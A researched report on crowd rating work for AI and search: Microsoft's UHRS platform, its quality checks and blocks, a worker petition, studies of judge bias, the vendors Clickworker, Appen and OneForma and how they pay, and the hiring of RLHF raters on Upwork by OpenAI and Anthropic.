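The worker sees a marketplace of tiles, one for each HITApp. Each tile shows the pay per item, the number of items available and the average time an item takes, according to *Complete tasks in the UHRS platform*, a help page on CrowdGen, Appen's site for workers. A worker can therefore estimate an hourly rate before starting. For example, an item that paid four cents and took 20 seconds would pay $7.20 an hour. Newcomers would probably earn less at first, because they have to read the guidelines and are slower than the average worker.

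A worker may also click on a tile that shows a number of items and find none to do. UHRS limits how many items each judge can complete in a HITApp, so the remaining ones may be reserved for other people. The owner may also have enough answers already but not have removed the file.

### Crowd judges and managed judges

Vendors supply both crowd judges and managed judges. Crowd judges sign up through a vendor, choose their own HITApps and earn a fixed sum for each item. A client or vendor recruits managed judges for particular work at an hourly rate.

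Crowd judges have more incentive to work quickly, because spending an extra minute on a difficult page lowers their earnings for that hour. Managed judges are paid by the hour, so they earn the same either way. Hourly pay suits work that requires long guidelines and careful reading, but the client pays for slow work. The judges in the main part of Thomas and colleagues' study were paid hourly. They read tens of pages of guidelines and examples and passed a qualification test before starting, and specialist auditors continued to check their scores.

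Vendors manage the UHRS workforce, so Microsoft staff have less direct contact with workers than Mechanical Turk's clients had. When Gray, Ali and colleagues surveyed workers on several platforms for *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), they attached the Mechanical Turk survey to ordinary labelling tasks and paid a bonus to anyone who completed it. They could not do this on UHRS, even though two of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, because the vendor arrangement left no way to pay a bonus for an extra task.

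### Four kinds of task

Workers often start with a qualification task, a set of questions with known answers. CrowdGen tells them to look for a "train" or "qualify" button on the tile and to study the reading material first. Some HITApps have no such test, so eligible workers can start immediately.

Normal tasks are the paid work, and their answers are unknown. They are mixed with hidden gold questions, which UHRS calls spam tasks because they help catch people who click at random. A judge cannot tell which items are gold questions and sees only an overall accuracy score on a report page.

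The fourth kind, which UHRS calls RTAs, opens a window with the correct answer and the reasoning behind it as soon as the judge answers. DarinaBalRoitshtain's glossary classes RTAs as training, while CrowdGen expands the name to "real-time audits" and says that they appear during paid work and measure quality. They seem to serve both purposes, and the petitioners treat them as part of the test that determines whether a worker can continue.

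### An illustrative task of 30 image pairs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Bing's staff want to know which of two pictures better matches a query. They load a task of 30 pairs, of which 25 are new and five are gold questions. Three judges each complete the task, producing 90 judgments, 75 on the new pairs and 15 on the gold questions.

With three judges and two possible answers, there is always a majority, and Bing takes it as the label. If each judge is right 85 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

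0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94.

The first term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Asking three judges instead of one therefore reduces the error rate from 15 to about 6 per cent, at three times the price. The benefit is smaller if judges tend to make the same mistakes, for example because the instructions are confusing.

Easy items may not need three judges. *How Many Workers to Ask?* analysed 250,000 answers that 3,000 UHRS workers gave to 2,700 items. Good judges made significantly fewer errors than bad ones on hard items, but there was little difference on easy items, except perhaps for the very worst judges. A task owner could save money by asking fewer people about easy items and more people, or better ones, about hard items. The analysis treated the majority's answer as correct, so it could not detect mistakes that most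 judges shared.

Next, Bing has to decide which judges to keep. Suppose it blocks anyone who gets fewer than eight of their first ten gold questions right. In this example, a judge has answered ten gold questions after two tasks. A judge whose true accuracy is 85 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of failing through bad luck. If one of the ten gold questions has the wrong answer on file, the chance of failing doubles to 36 per cent, because the judge will usually answer that question correctly and be marked wrong.

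Owners can also set a threshold for agreement with other judges, instead of or alongside gold questions. This requires no answer key, but a careful judge can lose points when two careless ones agree with each other. Kandylas and colleagues show a scorecard for a judge who chose the same side in every comparison, while other judges' answers were more evenly spread. They conclude that the judge was a bot or a spammer whom Bing could safely remove. This pattern is much stronger evidence of a bot or a spammer than a few missed gold questions.

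Alonso, a Microsoft data scientist on the BingDAT team, warns in a blog post against relying on the percentage of answers on which judges agree. Suppose 95 per cent of images are harmless, and two judges each label a random 95 per cent of them harmless without looking. They will still agree on about 90 per cent of the images. Alonso recommends statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which correct for the agreement expected by chance and would give these two judges a score of about zero. He adds that low agreement can mean that the task is unclear, in which case replacing the judges won't help.

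### Blocks and faulty test questions

The system can automatically block a judge who falls below a threshold from a HITApp, temporarily or permanently. The petitioners complained of mass blocks and of qualification tests whose official answers were "manifestly incorrect". They asked Microsoft to give a reason for every block, to have native speakers review the gold questions and to guarantee that someone would read appeals. They also asked for a private forum where they could discuss problems without fear of dismissal by their vendor.

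The petition took until August 2022 to reach 1,000 signatures. The workers who wrote it have a grievance, and they give no figures for how many tests were faulty. But Thomas and colleagues, writing from inside Microsoft, make part of the same criticism. They point out that owners know their tasks so well that they struggle to foresee what will confuse a judge, and can easily set thresholds too high. They also say that judges may fail because they are still learning, and suggest offering training or asking for feedback.

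Vendors have little power to fix these problems. CrowdGen tells workers that it does not design or control the HITApps. A worker who finds a fault has to report it to Microsoft by clicking a bug icon. CrowdGen also warns that questions about guidelines may go unanswered because there are so many. The worker's contract is with the vendor, which cannot correct the test, rather than with the person who can.

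An account's quality score also reflects one person's judgement only if that person works alone. Kala, a woman in Bangalore whom Gray and Suri interviewed, asked her two teenage sons whether a phrase contained adult content, because they knew more English slang than she did. Gray and colleagues also met a married couple who passed UHRS tasks to each other. The wife took search queries and the husband took visual work. Such help may well have improved the answers, but the accuracy scores then measured a household's work, and Microsoft could not have known who made each judgement.

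### What Bing learned about its judges

In April 2021 staff at Bing noticed that a measure of search quality had dropped by almost 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, nearly overnight. The measure was based on tens of thousands of labels a day and normally varied by about 0.1 points. Nobody had changed the judging system, and the staff knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the drop. They traced the problem to labels from a few days, especially those from judges in a few countries. When they collected new labels, the score returned to normal.

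Thomas and colleagues suspect the cause was a major religious festival, which began as the scores fell and which many people in those countries observed. Judges may have been tired or hungry. The researchers did not interview them and say they will never know for certain, but the incident illustrates their 2022 study's argument that seemingly random labelling errors often have ordinary human causes. The study drew on hundreds of millions of labels from hundreds of thousands of workers, though each analysis used only part of this data.

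The analysis of working hours used several hundred thousand page ratings. Judges gave much lower scores between 2 and 6 in the morning than in the middle of the day. Hourly averages ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 points above it. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for some judges being stricter than others. Two versions of Bing usually differ by a few points at most, so if judges rated the old version before dawn and the new one at lunchtime, the new one could appear better when it wasn't.

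The day of the week had a smaller effect, from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above it, and the pattern varied by country. American judges were more generous at weekends, and Spanish judges gave very low scores on Mondays.

Scores also rose by about 1.09 points for each hour of a working session, as judges worked faster and their ratings became more alike. Practice could explain the speed, but Thomas and colleagues think fatigue is more likely, because a tired judge may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check it. But the effect depended on the time of day, and scores fell during long sessions at night.

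The order and position of what judges saw also influenced their ratings. When the first rating in a session was Perfect, later Perfect ratings were 47 per cent more common than usual. In a separate test, 1,000 untrained judges compared two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a garish green background. The green page won 32 per cent of the votes when on the left and 21 per cent when on the right. Experienced judges comparing ordinary results favoured the left side by only about 2 per cent.

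Differences between judges were larger than most of these effects. After the researchers adjusted for session length, individual judges' baseline scores ranged from 7 to 79 out of 100. If an owner compares two search engines using different judges for each, the difference in scores may therefore mostly reflect differences between the judges.

The findings on hours, weekdays and fatigue come from managed judges, who had little reason to rush. These findings are weaker evidence about crowd judges, whose income depends on speed. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among less trained workers with an incentive to hurry, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Crowd judges can also choose when to stop, so they might avoid some of the fatigue.

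Another, much larger analysis covered more than 100,000 judges and over 300 million items in almost 3,000 HITApps. The average judge worked in 2.14 HITApps a day. Accuracy on gold questions fell by about 0.3 per cent for each additional HITApp, and judges who tried more HITApps also had more blocks. Switching may make judges careless, but the researchers note that some may switch because they are doing badly and want to avoid a block. Judges may also switch because a HITApp has run out of work.

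The researchers recommend rating competing search engines at the same time, showing each engine on the left equally often, and perhaps limiting how many pages a judge rates in a day. That limit would improve the labels but reduce workers' earnings, unless Microsoft paid more per label.

### Language models as search judges

By 2020, Microsoft was training software to imitate its human judges. Microsoft's *AI at Scale in Bing* describes a language model that rated possible search results on the same scale as the judges. The model was meant to improve Bing's ranking, and the human ratings remained the standard.

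In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), Thomas and colleagues had language models produce the relevance labels themselves. According to the summary in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), the models performed about as well as the assessors at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and substantially better than crowd judges. If that result applies to the work on UHRS, language models could replace the crowd judges more easily than the trained ones.

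Later research mostly supports using models to compare whole search engines. In a large comparison by Upadhyay and colleagues, summarised in the same article, model labels and reference labels ranked search systems in a similar order, though agreement was weaker on individual topics. A model can mislabel many pages and still identify the better search engine, provided its mistakes don't favour one engine. On Brazilian Portuguese collections, model labels produced similar rankings under measures that give most weight to the top of the list, but not under simple counts of relevant pages in the first ten results.

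Models also contradicted themselves less often than human annotators did in large experiments cited in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025). They aren't affected by fatigue or fasting, as people can be. But a model can make the same error repeatedly, and adding more labels from that model would not cancel out the error in the way that asking different people can.

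The case against fully replacing human assessors with models is strongest when someone needs to know why a page is relevant. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) asked models to mark the useful parts of relevant documents and found that they often chose different passages than people did. It concludes that models can substantially reduce human work but "cannot replace humans as assessors". *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar division in the field, with some studies finding that models with detailed instructions match or exceed human accuracy, and other researchers objecting to using model labels as the standard for judging search systems.

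The 2022 findings make agreement with human judges a weaker test of a model. When people's baselines differ by tens of points, a model that disagrees with one judge may be closer to what searchers want. This is a reason to compare models with searchers' own preferences, but somebody still has to find out what those are. Microsoft could use models for most routine ratings and keep a smaller group of trained judges to check them, which would leave less work for the crowd. How far it has done so on UHRS is unknown.

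### How much work UHRS offers

Work on UHRS was irregular even before language models could do much of it. Kala, whom Gray and Suri's team met during fieldwork between 2013 and 2015, checked for tasks almost every day but typically found no more than 15 hours of work a week. The petitioners asked Microsoft for substantially more work outside the United States. In the slides, Patel lists "task starvation" among the problems of running such a marketplace and notes that each worker can earn less when more workers are active.

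It is uncertain whether UHRS is still running in late 2026, and there is no reliable figure for how much work it offers. CrowdGen's help page, which was online in February 2026, described UHRS as a working platform where new items usually arrived during the working week, with more in some places than in others. But the page is undated, and it includes a notice that another product will launch "at the very end of August" without giving the year, so parts of it may be old. Microsoft was still buying human judgements in September 2026, when reviewers were comparing Copilot's images, but at least some of those reviewers came through Prolific.

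## Clickworker, Appen and OneForma: the vendors that supply workers to UHRS

A vendor arranges UHRS workers' access, answers their support requests and pays them, because Microsoft does not register workers itself. According to Clickworker's *What is UHRS?*, UHRS is a separate website, so workers need a vendor account for the contract and payment and a Microsoft login for the tasks.

In March 2026 Silva named three vendors with a direct connection to UHRS: Appen, Clickworker and OneForma. Appen's workers use CrowdGen, which Appen launched in September 2024 to replace Appen Connect. Clickworker now belongs to the data company LXT, and OneForma is Centific's worker platform. The workers who petitioned Microsoft in 2017 also named Lionbridge and iSoftStone among their vendors. By 2024 workers could also reach UHRS through Toloka, a data work platform whose help pages included a *UHRS FAQ*.

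### Getting in through Clickworker

Of the three current vendors, Clickworker explains its entry procedure most fully. A new user registers with Clickworker, opens its list of assessments and takes the one for UHRS. The first part tests English with simple questions, and anyone who scores below 80 per cent cannot continue. The second part introduces UHRS and helps the worker set up a LiveID (a Microsoft account). Clickworker's *How do I qualify for UHRS?* advises people to take the assessment when they can concentrate, because they cannot repeat it.

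Clickworker shows the UHRS job only to people whose payment details it has verified. Speakers of some languages must also verify their native language. Workers usually can't use an existing Microsoft account, because the address must begin with "cw_" followed by their Clickworker number, according to Clickworker's *I lost access or forgot my password for my LiveID*.

To start work, the worker logs into Clickworker, finds a task called "Go to UHRS and check out available projects" and follows its link to the UHRS login page. According to Clickworker's *How do I sign into UHRS?*, the login will fail if the browser fills in a private Microsoft account. Access lasts eight hours, and then the worker has to log in again through Clickworker. In UHRS, the worker chooses a HITApp and may have to pass a second test, set by someone at Microsoft, before doing any paid work.

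On 24 April 2026, Clickworker (2026) announced that the UHRS assessment was offline for routine maintenance, so newcomers could not qualify through Clickworker in the meantime. It asked workers not to open support tickets and promised to tell them when the assessment was back, but gave no date. The announcement is some evidence that UHRS was still running that spring, since Clickworker planned to restore the assessment.

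### Getting in through Appen or OneForma

Appen's procedure involves more waiting. The worker registers a Microsoft account with CrowdGen and waits for the project team to get in touch, which typically takes one to two weeks. After the worker passes the initial qualification, CrowdGen reviews their profile and sends another email when they can start. Passing a language quiz counts only if the worker was invited to take it.

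Some HITApps work only on a phone, so workers may also need the UHRS mobile app. On Android, they join a group through an Appen web page and wait 10 to 15 minutes for access to a test version of the app.

Appen also divides UHRS work into projects with code names. Caine covers side-by-side comparisons of search engines, Pasig covers product testing, and Whatcom covers the rest. A worker who belongs to both Caine and Whatcom has to remember which project each task counts towards.

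OneForma publishes more about its identity check than about UHRS. Some OneForma jobs require the check, for which applicants submit a government-issued identity document, a selfie and proof of address through Persona, an outside verification company. They usually get a result within minutes. Applicants can try again if a photograph is blurred, but OneForma may reject them outright if the document looks fraudulent, the details don't match their account or several attempts have failed. Rejected applicants cannot repeat the check or apply for jobs that require it, and can only contact support.

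Scekic (2026) gives a more cautious estimate in *Why Getting Verified Is Non-Negotiable on OneForma (And How to Do It)*, saying that verification sometimes takes up to seven days. Scekic also quotes a OneForma identity expert who assures workers that their data is "not shared with anyone". This can only mean anyone other than OneForma and Persona, because Persona receives the documents and lets people save them for reuse.

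The best description of how OneForma workers reach UHRS is *Oneforma UHRS*, an older post by a worker on Vocal, a site for self-published articles. Workers first passed a certification, then applied for a job in their area and waited a day or two for approval. The post's author found this similar to Appen's process but faster. It is unclear whether the UHRS job now also requires the identity check.

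### One person, one vendor, one country

A worker can have only one UHRS account, whichever vendor arranged it. CrowdGen tells applicants who already use UHRS through another vendor to look at its other projects instead. According to Clickworker, people who work through two vendors risk being permanently suspended from UHRS and losing every vendor account connected to them. OneForma apparently has the same rule. *New UHRS Update*, another worker's post on Vocal, quotes a OneForma email that limits each freelancer to one UHRS project at a time "across all vendors".

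Duplicate accounts would weaken Microsoft's quality checks. If three accounts judged a pair of images for Bing and two belonged to the same person, Microsoft would pay for three opinions but get only two. A blocked judge could also keep working from another account.

The rule also disadvantages honest workers, who can't keep a second vendor in reserve in case the first pays late. Anyone switching to Clickworker must delete their old account before taking its assessment, which they can take only once. If they fail, they have already lost their old access and have to start again with another vendor.

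Workers must also work from their own country. CrowdGen tells them not to log in from abroad or use a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a computer's location. Clickworker says that workers who do either lose access to UHRS until they log in again from home without a VPN. Travellers have to wait until they return, although Clickworker can adjust the profile of someone who plans to be away for more than six months.

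Clickworker's *Can I work on UHRS while I am abroad?* attributes the ban on using UHRS abroad to that platform's security policy, and says that people may do Clickworker's other tasks on holiday or business trips. The ban also helps task owners who choose judges by country, because a VPN would let a worker claim to be in a country with more work.

### What the vendors publish about pay

Workers can learn little about UHRS rates before they see the HITApp tiles. Clickworker's *Invoicing and Payment* gives a range from a few cents to two-digit euro sums, but the range covers all its projects, so it is of little use for choosing a UHRS vendor.

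Appen's promise to pay at least the local minimum wage would be hard to keep on UHRS through piece rates alone, because Appen controls neither the price of a HITApp nor the worker's speed. It would have to top up the earnings of workers who are slow or whose tasks pay poorly.

Two people may earn different amounts for similar work. CrowdGen tells workers that good quality improves their chances of a higher rate. Toloka's FAQ includes the question of why a friend's tasks paid a different amount. The amount Microsoft pays the vendors for each judgment is unknown, as is the share they keep.

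The payment rules are easier to compare.

| | Clickworker | Appen (CrowdGen) |
|---|---|---|
| When UHRS earnings arrive | In the next payment run after a 39-day wait; most runs are weekly | By the 14th of the month, for the previous month's work |
| Minimum payout | €10 for PayPal and EU bank transfers; $10 for US bank transfers; €20 or $20 for Payoneer; €20 for other bank transfers | Any sum larger than the transfer fee |
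| Main methods | PayPal, Payoneer, bank transfer, eWallet, Airtm | PayPal, Payoneer, bank transfer, Airtm, gift cards |

For OneForma, the worker's post on Vocal lists PayPal and Payoneer, but these may have changed.

Not every payment method is available in every country. Clickworker warns workers that if they can't use any of the options in their account, "unfortunately, we cannot pay you". It requires workers to verify their payment details before they start UHRS work, which also helps them find out about the problem before they have done any work.

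Appen's monthly schedule is simpler, but the company has not always kept to it. When it moved to CrowdGen in September 2024, problems transferring payment data delayed many workers' earnings, and some received only part of what Appen owed them. In *Message from Appen CEO Ryan Kolln*, Kolln (2024) apologised and said that over two-thirds of payments had gone out on time. He promised to send the rest within the week and to pay for October's work on schedule.

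In 2026 Clickworker announced that it would transfer some users' agreements from clickworker.com, Inc. to LXT AI Inc., which will then pay them. Workers in the United States must complete a new tax form, Canadians must supply their social insurance number if Clickworker does not have it, and Mexicans no longer need the American tax form. Accounts, logins and outstanding earnings carry over. The transfer formally depends on each worker's consent, but anyone who refuses the new terms may lose access to work.

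### One payment, from UHRS to a card in Egypt

Suppose a worker in Egypt completes tasks through Clickworker on Sunday 4 October 2026. The earnings appear in the worker's UHRS report within about 20 minutes. Early the next week, say on Monday 12 October, Clickworker's staff manually credit the full Sunday-to-Saturday week's earnings as a bonus. Under the rules in Clickworker's *How does UHRS payment work?*, the money becomes payable 39 days later, on Friday 20 November. If that is too late for that week's payment run, the money reaches PayPal between 25 and 27 November, more than seven weeks after the work.

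A worker interviewed for *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) described the same 39-day wait, after which the money stayed in PayPal until the beginning of the next month, when the worker could have it transferred to a card. In this example, that would be early December, about 58 days after the work.

The banks the worker contacted said they no longer dealt with PayPal, so the worker got a card from the Egyptian post office instead. It cost 120 Egyptian pounds to set up (about $2.50 at the study's exchange rate), plus about 15 pounds (30 cents) every three months. The Egyptian workers surveyed earned an average of $1.22 an hour, so the setup fee was equal to about two hours' pay.

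This is one person's account, but the 39 days match Clickworker's rule exactly. Clickworker gives no reason for the delay. It may be waiting for Microsoft to pay, in which case workers are effectively giving both companies an interest-free loan.

Appen would pay the worker the same earnings by 14 November, after 41 days. Payment for work done on 31 October would arrive by the same date, after two weeks. Appen's third-party fees would matter more, though. CrowdGen's *Payout options and fees* lists a charge of $2.56 plus 1.59 per cent for a bank transfer to Egypt, or $2.88 on a $20 payment. PayPal would charge only 40 cents, but the worker would then need a way to withdraw the money.

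Appen holds back payments that are smaller than the transfer fee and adds them to a later month's payment. The fee for an Egyptian bank transfer is about $2.60, so a worker owed $3 would apparently still be paid that month and would receive 39 cents.

In the Egyptian survey, which covered many platforms besides UHRS, 120 workers reported using unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt.

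### Who deals with a block or a missing payment

A worker who has a problem must first find out which company can fix it. Clickworker's *UHRS says my account is not a valid UHRS account* explains that Clickworker can correct a LiveID it has recorded wrongly. Workers who have lost their LiveID password must first try Microsoft's ordinary customer service, and Clickworker will help them set up a new LiveID if that fails. A block from a HITApp is harder to resolve, because the vendor can do little more than appeal.

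A vendor may be unable to see that UHRS has blocked one of its workers. In September 2024 a new worker completed the training for a task, logged out and then found a message that UHRS had blocked them. Toloka, the worker's vendor, found no restriction on its side. The worker asked for help on Microsoft's public forum (*Blocked from UHRS work*, 2024). Three days later someone replied that the UHRS team did not provide support there, and suggested Reddit and a help page run by Clickworker, a different vendor. Another user called this "terrible support" the following February.

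Vendors are more clearly responsible for missing payments, but the record of the work is in Microsoft's system. Clickworker can't import that record automatically, according to its *Why don’t UHRS earnings appear in my work history?*, so workers have to check the UHRS report themselves. CrowdGen's workers can open a ticket to dispute the hours or units on their account. But if Microsoft's count is wrong, a vendor that pays according to that count can't resolve the dispute alone.

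Clickworker says it has no influence over how much work UHRS offers or what kind, and Appen says it does not control how often tasks arrive. CrowdGen tells workers to report illegal content involving children directly to Microsoft through a web form, using an Appen email address instead of their own, and says that Microsoft passes the information to the authorities.

### What the petitioners wanted from Microsoft

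The UHRS petition, addressed to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was largely about this division of responsibility. The petitioners complained that Microsoft told workers and vendors little about the mass blocks and faulty tests. They argued that a stated reason for each block would help vendors decide whether to support an appeal.

Several of their demands would have required little from Microsoft. They wanted current guidelines for every HITApp, training that workers could repeat, and a "skip" button on every item so that nobody had to judge something they didn't understand. They also asked Microsoft to test HITApps more carefully before release and to take one down if it blocked a disproportionate number of people.

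The petitioners did not ask for higher pay. They called the pay "competitive", although they said many of them had no other income. They may have meant it, or they may have thought a polite request was more likely to succeed, so the petition is better evidence of anger about arbitrary blocks than of satisfaction with pay.

The petition *Asking Microsoft for fair treatment of UHRS workers* had 25 signatures after about a week and only 100 by September 2019, but later reached 1,000. The count doesn't show how many signatories worked on UHRS, but the late growth suggests that the complaints continued after the incidents of 2017.

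The organisers planned to email the signatures to Microsoft once they had enough, but did not say how many they needed. In June 2026 the petition's page still had no record that it had been delivered or that Microsoft or the vendors had replied. The organisers could have sent it without updating the page, so it is unclear whether Microsoft ignored the petition or never received it.

Workers have since built an unofficial version of the forum the petition asked for. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues about starting a worldwide UHRS group on Facebook and WhatsApp that had grown to about 20 groups. Workers can use such groups to compare vendors and warn each other about faulty tests, but no one at Microsoft has to respond to them. Protest can also be risky. Another worker in the study said people who complained together about a pay cut "took a ban", though the platform isn't named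 in the quotation.

### Microsoft's human rights assessment

In 2024 Microsoft commissioned an assessment of how it could respect human rights when developing and deploying generative AI, according to its *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025). Silva reports that the assessment identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions among the risks to data workers in Microsoft's AI supply chain. This shows that Microsoft was aware of the risks, but it does not establish that any particular vendor underpaid its UHRS workers.

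Microsoft requires its suppliers to give their employees fair pay, benefits and healthy working conditions. In the United States, suppliers must also provide paid time off and paid parental leave. UHRS workers who are independent contractors are not the vendor's employees, so on a plain reading these requirements may not cover them.

The complaints procedure looks more open. People can report human rights concerns anonymously at any hour, by phone or online, through Microsoft's Integrity Portal. It covers suppliers' employees, and Microsoft says its complaint channels are also open to outsiders, so a UHRS contractor could probably use it. The portal might be a sensible place to report a vendor that refuses to pay, but it seems much less suited to a dispute over whether the answer to a gold question is wrong, the kind of complaint that led to the petition.

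### How a company becomes a UHRS vendor

Microsoft's criteria for choosing UHRS vendors are not publicly known. In December 2019, a user asked on Microsoft's public forum how to become one (*How I can be a vendor for Microsoft’s proprietary crowdsourcing platform?*, 2019). The only replies came in 2021, from two people asking whether the user had found an answer, one of whom wanted their own company to join. The user had also asked where to find the vendor portal, in a separate post on the same day as the first, and nobody replied.

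In August 2024, a worker asked how to get a UHRS "vendor licence", saying that problems with a vendor were keeping people from receiving their UHRS earnings. The reply, in *How i can get UHRS vendor licence?* (2024), described Microsoft's general partner programmes and advised the worker to apply to a company that already had access. It gave no requirements for dealing with Microsoft directly.

This is weak evidence of how Microsoft chooses vendors, because established data companies presumably negotiate with its purchasing staff in private and a technical support forum is an unlikely place to win a contract. But outsiders still cannot tell whether Microsoft considers pay, payment delays or complaint handling when it selects a vendor.

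Microsoft has a more public arrangement for customers of its cloud service, Azure, who can choose a labelling company from an online marketplace. Microsoft's *Work with a data labeling vendor company* tells these customers to contract with the company and pay it directly, because Microsoft is not a party to the agreement. Silva found it unclear what criteria Microsoft uses to review the list of companies. On UHRS, Microsoft is the client, so it could require prompt payment and a working appeals process in its contracts with vendors.

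## Upwork: hiring raters as individual freelancers

An AI developer that wants to choose its own raters without a vendor can hire them individually on Upwork. Upwork is a general freelance marketplace, which also includes web designers and accountants, and it advertises more than 18 million freelancers in 180 countries. Data work seems to be a small part of its business, but OpenAI and Anthropic both found raters there for the research projects that led to ChatGPT and Claude.

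### From job post to review

A client starts by posting a job, which is free. According to Upwork's *Flexible pricing that scales with your business*, the client can describe the project in a sentence or two and have AI software draft the post. The client can then wait for applications or invite up to 30 people per post on the free Basic plan and 60 on Business Plus. Uma, Upwork's AI hiring agent, also invites candidates and draws up a shortlist in under six hours.

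Freelancers reply with proposals, and the client compares their rates, ratings and past work before interviewing a few. Upwork's page for clients who need people to rate AI outputs, *Hire the Best RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) Specialists*, describes the same steps as for any other job.

Clients have to organise any test of rating ability themselves. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that searched the web to answer questions, OpenAI gave candidates a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers also did about 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every rater, and tracked how often raters agreed with the researchers and with each other. These comparisons worked much like gold questions, except that the reference answers were the researchers' own opinions.

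The contract is either hourly or fixed-price. On an hourly contract, Upwork's software records the freelancer's time and activity, and the client can read an AI-written summary of the week before approving payment. On a fixed-price contract, the client pays for each stage, or milestone, into escrow, and Upwork holds the money until the client approves the work.

Upwork's tools cover hiring, messages, files and payment, so the client needs its own software for the rating. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI built its raters a website that let it assign different comparisons to different people.

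After a job, the client's feedback goes on the freelancer's profile, where later clients can read it. Freelancers review clients too, but the average client scores 4.9 out of 5 across more than two million reviews, according to Upwork's *Find the Best Data Annotation Jobs*. Freelancers can therefore learn little from a high score about whether a client pays promptly.

### What it takes to get hired

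A freelancer creates a profile with their skills, education, experience and hourly rate, and Upwork verifies their identity and location. Freelancers pay to apply for jobs with credits called Connects, which cost 15 cents each according to *Platform Fee Loss Calculator*, a page published by a rival marketplace, Jobbers.io. A paid membership gives freelancers more Connects each month and lets them see more about competing bids. They can also pay to make their profiles more prominent.

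Upwork deducts a service fee of 0 to 15 per cent from the freelancer's earnings. The freelancer sees the percentage before sending a proposal, and it stays the same for the whole contract, so they can allow for it in their rate. Someone who wants to keep $20 an hour after a 10 per cent fee has to charge $22.22.

Newcomers have no work history on the platform, much as new Mechanical Turk workers had no approval rates. History may matter a little less than it used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, covering almost 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who got hired after ChatGPT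 appeared, while the hourly rate became more useful.

That change is modest, and a good profile kept most of its value. The result also applies to broad categories of work that chatbots can do. Clients who want a doctor to check medical answers may still care a great deal about a medical degree.

### What 100 hours of rating cost

A client who hires one rater for 100 hours at $20 an hour pays $2,000 for the work. Upwork also charges the client a percentage on top and, on the Basic plan, a one-time fee of $0.99 to $14.99 for each new contract, according to its *Contract Initiation Fee*.

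Upwork's pricing page lists the Basic percentage as 5 per cent, while its help centre lists it as up to 7.99 per cent, or 3 per cent for eligible Americans who pay from a bank account. The pricing page also contains alternative answers marked for a "Treatment" and a "Control" group, so Upwork may be testing different prices on different customers. The Business Plus percentages come from Upwork's *Business Plus Fees for clients*.

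| Client's plan | Percentage fee | Total cost to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, advertised rate | 5% | $2,100.99 to $2,114.99 |
| Basic, highest rate | 7.99% | $2,160.79 to $2,174.79 |
| Basic, eligible US bank account | 3% | $2,060.99 to $2,074.99 |
| Business Plus | 10% | $2,200 |
| Business Plus, eligible US bank account | 8% | $2,160 |

The rater receives $1,800 if the service fee is 10 per cent and $1,700 if it is 15. At the advertised Basic rate and a 10 per cent service fee, Upwork keeps 14 to 15 per cent of what the client spends. Amazon's 20 per cent fee on an ordinary Mechanical Turk task came to about 17 per cent of the client's spending, so the two platforms cost about the same for this amount of work.

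The rater's real hourly rate is lower because nobody pays for the time spent looking for work. Say the rater spent ten hours reading posts and writing proposals, five hours on an unpaid test, and $22.50 on 150 Connects. They then earned $1,777.50 for 115 hours, or $15.46 an hour. The length of the contract can matter more to a freelancer than the advertised rate. If the client had ended the project after ten hours of rating, the rater would have earned $157.50 for 25 hours, or $6.30 an hour.

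### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, though it is unclear how many came from each platform. According to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI chose them partly by testing how well they could recognise and respond to sensitive prompts, and how often they agreed with its researchers on a rating task.

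The researchers kept the group small because they wanted close communication with people who did the work full-time. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical analysis of the system, quotes OpenAI's description of training the raters and writing detailed instructions for each task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenAI revised the instructions during the project, in response to feedback and as it worked out what it wanted to measure. Such revisions would have been harder with thousands of anonymous workers who might do one task and never return.

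The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another at about the same rate in the earlier summarisation project, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the judgements. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same sources to evaluate the finished models, without giving them the screening test. This group agreed more often, 77 per cent of the time, though the screening may have improved the work in other ways, particularly on sensitive prompts.

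Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. About 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. The 21 raters who answered a similar survey for the summarisation project were more likely to be white and American. Ouyang and colleagues say their contractors, who mainly spoke English, were clearly not representative of everyone who would use or be affected by the models.

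OpenAI's WebGPT project outgrew Upwork. It began with ten freelancers hired there, and OpenAI then brought in 46 more people through a vendor, Surge AI. The Upwork freelancers produced about a quarter of the data, roughly one and a half times as much per person as the Surge workers. OpenAI paid everyone by the hour, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. Five people produced about half of all the data, so the model depended heavily on their judgement.

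### Anthropic's crowdworkers, and what it discloses now

Anthropic recruited workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork for its 2022 assistant, the forerunner of Claude. The workers chatted with a model and repeatedly chose the better of two replies. In a separate part of the project, they tried to provoke harmful answers.

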